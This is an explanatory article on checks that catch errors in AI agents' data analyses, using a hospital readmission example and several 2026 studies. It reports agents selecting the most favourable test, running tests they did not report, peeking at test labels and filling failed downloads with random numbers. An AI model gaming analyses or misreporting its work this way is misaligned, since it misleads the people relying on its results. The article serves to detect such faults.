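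The tenth case is still open. A paper attributed the rise in a rare head and neck cancer mainly to tumours in the nasal cavity, but a direct comparison showed no significant difference between the nasal and non-nasal trends. The reviewer thought the case needed a statistician's advice.

The researchers also had two agents study each paper's question from scratch. In the 39 reports that covered a comparable period, a language model found nothing that contradicted a paper's central conclusion.

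This is good evidence that agents find few serious problems in these papers, but weaker evidence that few exist. The expert looked only at cases the agents had flagged, so the review couldn't reveal what they had missed. All the tests used the same registry as the original papers, so an error in its records would have affected every analysis alike. Ten cases is also a small number, and the reviewer was one of the study's authors.

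### What could explain the difference

Much of the gap probably comes from differences in the kind of claim being made. Many of the cancer findings are descriptive, such as the average age at which women develop a certain tumour. The management and finance papers mostly estimate what a policy or event caused, which requires a comparison group and assumptions about what would have happened otherwise. The hospital's 30-day return rate of 14% is a descriptive claim like those cancer findings, while the effect of the calls is a causal claim like those in the finance papers.

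The finance results offer some support for this. Claims about an event's direct effect held in 65% of specifications on average, compared with 26% for effects one step further down the causal chain and 22% for more distant ones. However, only eight claims were about direct effects.

The failure rate also depends on the amount of data. A cancer registry covers large populations, so a modest change to the analysis rarely makes a clear trend statistically insignificant. Several of the ten management papers studied treatments given to only a few groups, where the choice of significance test can determine whether an effect is significant.

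The tests also differed in severity. The agents in the cancer study changed one choice at a time, while those in the other two studies changed several at once. The finance figures suggest that this explains only part of the gap, because even a single change reduced the survival rate of finance claims from 81% to 64%. The studies also defined failure differently. A finance claim fails in a specification if its p-value is 0.10 or higher, whereas a cancer finding was flagged only if a model judged that the change seriously affected a conclusion.

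Specialist review may account for some of the rest. In the cancer study, an expert rejected or played down nine of ten alternatives that agents had considered both defensible and important. In the management and finance studies, agents decided which specifications were defensible, and no specialist in each paper's subject reviewed them. A specialist might have removed many of the specifications in which the published claims failed, but might also have removed some in which they survived, as the placebo test did for paper J.

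## Which checks find the errors that rerunning preserves?

A check can expose a preserved error only if it varies or inspects the thing that is wrong. Rerunning varies little beyond the machine, the software and the seed, but six other kinds of check reach further:

| Check | What it varies or inspects | An error it exposes | An error it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null data | The data, with the signal removed | A formula that finds effects in noise | Nurses mostly called healthier patients. |
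| Known answer | The data, with an effect of known size added | The script reads hours as days. | The table lacks readmissions to other hospitals. |
| Placebo outcome | The outcome, replaced by one that calls can't affect | The two groups already differed before anyone called. | Patients who are back in hospital can't answer the phone. |
| Changed choices | One decision in the script | The result depends on counting booked returns. | A fault that every version of the script shares |
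| Code and logs | The record of what the agent did | The agent ran 19 tests that it didn't report. | Wrong labels in the data file |
| New data | The sample | A chance finding | Next year the nurses skip the same kind of patient. |

### Data with nothing to find

In a null-data test, the checker destroys the relationship under study and runs the pipeline again. The hospital manager could shuffle the call column, so each patient gets some other patient's "yes" or "no". Calls and readmissions are then related only by chance, and a sound script should find a significant effect in about 5% of shuffles, or about 10 times in 200. More than about 17 would be a reason to look for a fault.

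The manager has to shuffle the calls in the same way the hospital assigned them. In the earlier example, half of the 160 nurses call all their patients, and the script's standard error doesn't account for the grouping by nurse. If the manager shuffles the calls patient by patient, every nurse has a mixture of called and uncalled patients, so the usual formula is about right and the script passes. If the manager instead picks 80 nurses at random and treats all their patients as called, the script finds a significant effect in 42% of shuffles, or about 84 out of 200.

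The shuffle must also come before the first step that uses the outcome. In the cancer microbiome case, shuffling the cancer types after normalisation would have separated the artificial markers from the cancers they marked, so the pipeline would have passed the check.

Even a well-designed shuffle misses selection if the checker reruns only the script. The script contains only the test the agent kept, no matter how many groups of patients the agent searched, so it gives false alarms in the expected 5% of shuffles. The checker has to give the agent the shuffled table and repeat the original request to expose the search.

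### The Yes check and the Overlap check

In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) test the agent, not just its script. They gave OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2-Codex, 11 datasets from published research, each with a yes-or-no question. The agent analysed the data and answered on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

For the null data, they shuffled every column independently. They also made one of five changes to each run, on the real and the shuffled data alike, that should not affect a competent analyst's answer:

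- adding columns that have nothing to do with the question
- replacing the column names with labels such as "feature1"
- swapping the column names around while leaving the values and the written descriptions as they were
- opening the question with a strong belief that the answer is yes
- opening it with a strong belief that the answer is no

Swapping the column names is the riskiest of these changes, since an analyst who trusts the names could analyse the wrong columns. But the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores on any dataset. With 20 runs for each change, every dataset had 100 runs on real data and 100 on shuffled data.

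The Yes check tests whether the average score on the real data is reliably above 50. The researchers drew 100 scores at random from the 100 real-data runs, with repeats allowed, and averaged them. They did this 10,000 times. The p-value is roughly the share of those averages at or below 50, and the dataset passes if the p-value is below 0.05.

The Overlap check compares the real-data scores with the shuffled-data scores. Let f(x) be the density of real-data scores at x, meaning how heavily the runs concentrate there, and g(x) the same for shuffled data. The overlap is

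OVL = ∫ min(f(x), g(x)) dx, taken from 0 to 100.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, if 30% of real-data runs and 95% of shuffled-data runs score below 50, the smaller share is 30% below 50 and 5% at 50 or above, which add up to an overlap of 0.35. The overlap ranges from 0 for completely separate distributions to 1 for identical ones. Rewolinski and colleagues require an overlap below 0.2 to pass.

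Five datasets passed both checks, five failed both, and one passed only the Yes check. A single run could have misled a user about any of the six that failed at least one check, because every dataset produced at least one "yes".

The odd one out asked whether a lower ratio of students to teachers goes with better school results. It is useful to compare it with a dataset that passed both checks, on whether gender affects mortgage approval:

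| | Student–teacher ratio | Mortgage approval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score, real data (standard deviation) | 55.8 (19.9) | 53.5 (16.4) |
| Mean score, shuffled data (standard deviation) | 17.3 (11.1) | 29.8 (5.8) |
| p-value in the Yes check | 0.0016 | 0.0228 |
| Overlap | 0.280 | 0.102 |

With 100 runs, the standard error of the schools average is 19.9 / √100, or about 2 points. The average of 55.8 is 2.9 standard errors above 50, and only about 15 of the 10,000 redrawn averages fell to 50 or below. The analysis clearly passes the Yes check, but its overlap of 0.28 fails the overlap check. Rewolinski and colleagues interpret this failure as a sign that the positive conclusion may not be grounded in the data.

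That reading seems too harsh. Shuffling the schools data lowered the average score by 38 points, compared with 24 points for mortgages, so the agent was clearly responding to something in the table. More likely, its answers on the real data varied so much that some fell within the usual range of answers to noise. The question leaves room for this variation, because an agent could compare schools directly or adjust for family income first. The verdict also depends on the limit chosen, since the schools dataset would have passed at 0.3.

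For eight of the 11 datasets, five to ten runs nearly always gave the same classification as the full 100. But the schools dataset got its final classification less than half the time with fewer than about 50 runs, and the mortgage dataset needed about 100 runs for its classification to settle.

Some affirmative answers on shuffled data came from misread statistics. In one run, the agent reported p-values of 0.78 and 0.87 for the claim that having children reduces extramarital affairs, then gave the claim a score of 80. In other runs, it tried several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one. Asking another agent to estimate how stable a conclusion was did not replace the repeated runs. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual results on real data and 0.18 on shuffled data.

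### Why a stable error passes both checks

In the version where nurses skipped most patients with booked chemotherapy, the hospital's analysis would easily pass both checks, even though booked sessions produced the whole apparent benefit. The difference of −4.6 points is almost six standard errors from zero, so nearly every run on the real table would return yes. Shuffling every column removes the difference, so nearly every run on the shuffled table would return no. The average would therefore be high and the overlap close to zero.

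The booked sessions are a confounder, and shuffling breaks the confounder's links along with the link between calls and returns. A difference between the real and shuffled results therefore shows that the table contains a relationship, but not what caused it.

A wrong measure goes undetected for a similar reason. If the table records only returns to this hospital, every run on the real data uses the same incomplete column, and renaming the column or rewording the question doesn't add returns to other hospitals.

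### Data with a known answer

A script that always reports "no effect" passes every null-data test, so the manager also needs to check whether the script can find an effect that exists, and one way is to plant an effect in the data. The manager shuffles the call column and runs the script, then deletes the next admission of 80 called patients who returned within 30 days and runs it again. Since 80 is 2% of the 4,000 called patients, the reported difference should change by about 2 percentage points. If the script reads hours as days, it would count only returns within 30 hours, so the difference would change by much less. If the script reverses the sign, the difference would change in the wrong direction.

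Rewolinski and colleagues used a more general method to test their own checks. They fitted a regression to each real dataset, kept its predictions as the signal and added random noise. To make the signal explain a share v of the variation in the outcome, the noise needs a standard deviation of

σ(noise) = σ(signal) × √((1 − v) / v).

The noise is three times as large as the signal for v = 10% and about ten times as large for v = 1%. As the signal grew, the agent's scores generally rose and the overlap with null data fell. Scores correctly went down for two datasets because the relationship ran in the opposite direction to the one in the question.

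They also used the 1% datasets as a stricter comparison than pure noise. The mortgage dataset and one on football referees then no longer passed, because the agent tended to answer yes even when the signal was that weak. This version suits a manager who wants to know whether the calls prevent enough readmissions to justify the nurses' time, not just whether they prevent any.

Luo and colleagues used a similar method to look for peeking. They flipped test labels, which fixed in advance the highest score possible without peeking. But a simulation contains only the complications its designer thought of. If the manager doesn't know that some patients go to other hospitals, the simulation won't include those visits, and the script will still recover the planted effect perfectly.

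### Outcomes that the calls cannot affect

A placebo test keeps the real data but replaces the outcome with one that the treatment can't have changed. The hospital's table includes one such outcome, whether each patient had another discharge in the 30 days before this one. A call made after this discharge can't affect that, so any difference between the groups must come from luck or from who got the calls.

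Suppose 8% of the called patients had such an earlier discharge, compared with 13% of the others. The script, run on this outcome, would report that calls reduced these hospital stays by 5 percentage points, even though the stays ended before the calls. This impossible result reveals the influence of the chemotherapy patients, who have regularly scheduled hospital stays.

The test can also help with a smaller difference. After the agent removed everyone with a booked return, the patients who got calls returned 1.4 points more often than the rest. If they also had an earlier discharge 1.4 points more often, the apparent harm is no larger than the difference that existed before the calls, and probably reflects nurses calling the patients who worried them.

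An earlier outcome can't reveal a bias that begins after discharge, such as the missed calls to patients who are already back in hospital.

### Changed choices

Changing one decision in the script at a time shows whether the result depends on it, as the hospital's result depends on the booked returns. It is hard to know which decisions to change. For the ten management papers, the agents in Gao and Xiao's system listed 138 to 266 options per paper, across 10 to 28 decisions. Another agent rated 952 of the 1,857 options valid, 624 questionable and 281 invalid. To find the decisions that matter, Gao and Xiao compare how often the published conclusion holds under each option. In paper A, it holds in 58% of specifications with the published definition of the outcome and in 2% with an alternative, a gap of 56 percentage points. In each of the eight papers whose conclusion held in at least one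 specification, at least one decision had a gap of 15 points or more.

Many of the decisive choices looked routine, such as a data-cleaning rule or the pool of units used for comparison, and the papers discussed them little or not at all. A checker with little time should therefore start with the choices that the report doesn't mention. It also helps to ask more than one model for the list. In every case that Gao and Xiao observed where a second model missed an option, its assessment was more favourable to the paper.

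Varying the choices doesn't help with a fault that all the versions share, such as the missing readmissions to other hospitals.

### Code and logs

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo and colleagues measured how much an agent's code and logs, or execution traces, help an auditor. They assembled 200 AI-written projects for each of four flaws, half with the flaw and half without. They planted the flaws that the AI systems had rarely or never produced. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training data included the test data, and edited the logs to match.

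A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then judged each project, once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code as well. Guessing would be right half the time:

| Flaw | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, with logs and code | False alarms, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
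| Results selected by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper's second version for figures of 55% and 82%. In both pairs of figures, a model did little better than guessing until it was given information about how the agent worked.

The error rates in the table show how much a clean verdict lowers the chance of a flaw. If 30 of 100 analyses contain one of these flaws, a clean verdict based on the paper alone lowers the chance only from 30% to 29%, because the model detected 47% of flaws and raised false alarms on 44% of sound projects. With logs and code, it detected 78% of flaws, and a clean verdict lowers the chance to 12%. But 47% of the analyses it flags would be sound, so somebody has to check each objection. The test was also easier than an ordinary audit, because the instructions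 told the model which flaw to look for and how. However, the model dates from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

AI reviewers can find real errors this way. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, and one scientist credited an AI reviewer with finding a bias in the code that "no other reviewer could have found from reading the manuscript alone". It is harder to establish how often AI auditors are right, because the labels used to score them may be wrong. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) tests them on scientific code from a benchmark that sometimes rejects correct solutions, so some of the code labelled defective may be correct.

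Logs and code don't reveal errors that entered the data earlier, such as the swapped labels in the Duke cancer study.

### A reviewer that can stop the work

An audit is more useful if it happens before anyone has seen the results. In Gao and Xiao's system, no agent checks its own work. One agent writes the code for all the specifications, and a second agent compares that code with the approved list of options and the raw data. The second agent grades each problem as minor, major or a "blocker", which makes the results untrustworthy until the first agent fixes it. The system releases no results while a blocker remains.

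Across the ten papers, the reviewing agents recorded five blockers and about 40 major problems. Most were ordinary programming faults, but two were statistical errors that would have produced plausible numbers. In one, an agent presented an invalid permutation procedure as a randomisation test. Such a test is valid only if it reassigns the treatment in ways that could have happened, which is why the hospital manager has to keep each nurse's patients together when shuffling if nurses decide whom to call. In the other, the real effect contaminated a placebo test. The reviewing agents caught both errors before the human researchers reviewed the same material.

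Paper A shows how a placebo test can become contaminated. It studies a policy that began on a single date, and the agents re-estimated the effect at 172 false dates to see how large an effect could arise by chance. Most of the false dates close to the real one had the real date inside their time window, so comparisons that were meant to contain no effect included the policy's. The review moved the false dates further away. The p-values from two joint tests of the paper's specifications then fell from 0.09 and 0.12 to 0.035 and 0.006, which strengthened the paper's case. A third model later objected to the whole procedure, on the grounds that the policy's date had not been chosen at random.

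A complete assessment, including the review, cost $28 to $96 per paper (median $56) and took two to five hours of agent time. The tally of problems doesn't show how many the reviewing agents missed.

### Guardrails while the agent works

Some checks can run inside the pipeline, such as RADAR's checks on queries and MLE-STAR's leakage checker. Kuznetsov and colleagues propose a fuller set for the Earth sciences, where small omissions easily go unnoticed. They describe an agent that calculated the water balance of large river basins without weighting each grid cell by the share of it covered by land. The code ran without an error message, and its figures were within a few per cent of the correct ones. When the researchers restricted the same models to validated tools, the share of tasks solved at the first attempt rose from about 5% to 82%, though there were only seven tasks.

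The proposed guardrails have five parts:

1. Before the code runs, a program scans it for known mistakes. One is a plain average over a map grid. A cell at 60° latitude covers half the area of one at the equator, so a plain average gives the polar regions too much weight. The program also looks for results typed into the code.
2. The agent uses tested functions that handle units, calendars and missing values correctly, and has to record any exception.
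3. While the code runs, automatic tests check that the values are physically possible and that totals which should stay constant do so.
4. Reviewing agents built on different companies' models criticise the method, and have to base their verdict on rerunning the code and on the automatic tests.
5. The system saves the data versions, software, code and log with the result.

Several of these rules came from failures the researchers had seen. After a failed download, agents had filled in the missing climate variables with random numbers. In another of their systems, a query passed latitude and longitude in the wrong order for more than two years, so it returned species from the wrong part of the planet. The language model explained away the odd results, in one case treating a deep-sea fish in an answer about an inland garden as a sign that the sea was near.

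Kuznetsov and colleagues want agents to submit the saved record with every result, but warn that a faithfully rerun pipeline "reproduces its own bugs". The automatic tests are meant to catch some of those bugs, but they can detect only violations of rules that somebody has written down. One of their pipelines subtracted past weather records from a climate model's future projections and reported the difference as climate change. Part of the difference was the model's bias, most of which could have been removed by comparing the projections with the model's own simulation of the past. Both datasets were correct and had the right units, and only a reviewer noticed the problem.

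For the hospital, useful automatic tests would include a count of the patients removed at each step and a check that no "next admission" comes before the discharge. Neither would detect a booked chemotherapy session wrongly counted as a readmission.

### New data

A new sample exposes findings that depended on luck, such as a benefit for patients over 75 who left on a Friday. If the calls do nothing, next year's discharges have only a 2.5% chance of showing a significant benefit for that group. The manager has to finalize the script before the new data arrive, because an agent that can change it afterwards can search again for a significant result.

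New data of the same kind would have the same bias, because the nurses would still skip patients with booked chemotherapy. A lottery would remove that bias, but the hospital would need about 3,500 patients in each group, or nearly 11 months of discharges, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall in readmissions from 11% to 9%. Finding the missing readmissions would require records from the region's other hospitals.

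### What to check in one hour

With an hour before a decision, the manager should start with the checks most likely to overturn the claim. Meanwhile, a separate agent can rerun the script in a clean environment and list every analysis the first agent tried and every group of patients it removed. The second agent gets the table, the script and the log, but not the report.

1. **Definitions (10 minutes).** Write the question in one sentence, then find the lines of the script that decide who counts as a patient, what counts as a call and what counts as a readmission. The manager would see here that the script counts every return.
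2. **A conversation with a nurse (10 minutes).** Ask what an empty cell means, when the nurses call, whom they skip and where else patients go.
3. **The most doubtful choice (10 minutes).** Leave out the booked returns and run the script again. The benefit disappears, and the manager can already reject the report's conclusion. The remaining steps apply to the corrected script.
4. **A placebo outcome (10 minutes).** Compare how many patients in each group had an earlier discharge in the previous 30 days.
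5. **Shuffled and planted data (10 minutes).** Shuffle the calls in the way the hospital assigned them, count the false alarms, then plant an effect of 2 points and see whether the script finds it.
6. **The background agent's list (10 minutes).** Look for analyses that the report omits, and confirm each objection in the code before acting on it.

An agent could write the code for all of these steps, but several decisions depend on knowing the hospital. Somebody has to decide that a booked session doesn't count as a readmission for this question, that a call can't have affected the placebo outcome, and that the units to shuffle are nurses rather than patients. Somebody also has to judge which alternative analyses are reasonable and how large a benefit would justify the nurses' time.

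Models disagree most about what to measure and in whom. When Gao and Xiao had a second model rate the options for the same ten papers, it agreed with the original ratings on 60% of the options that concerned these decisions, compared with 74% of those that concerned statistical methods.
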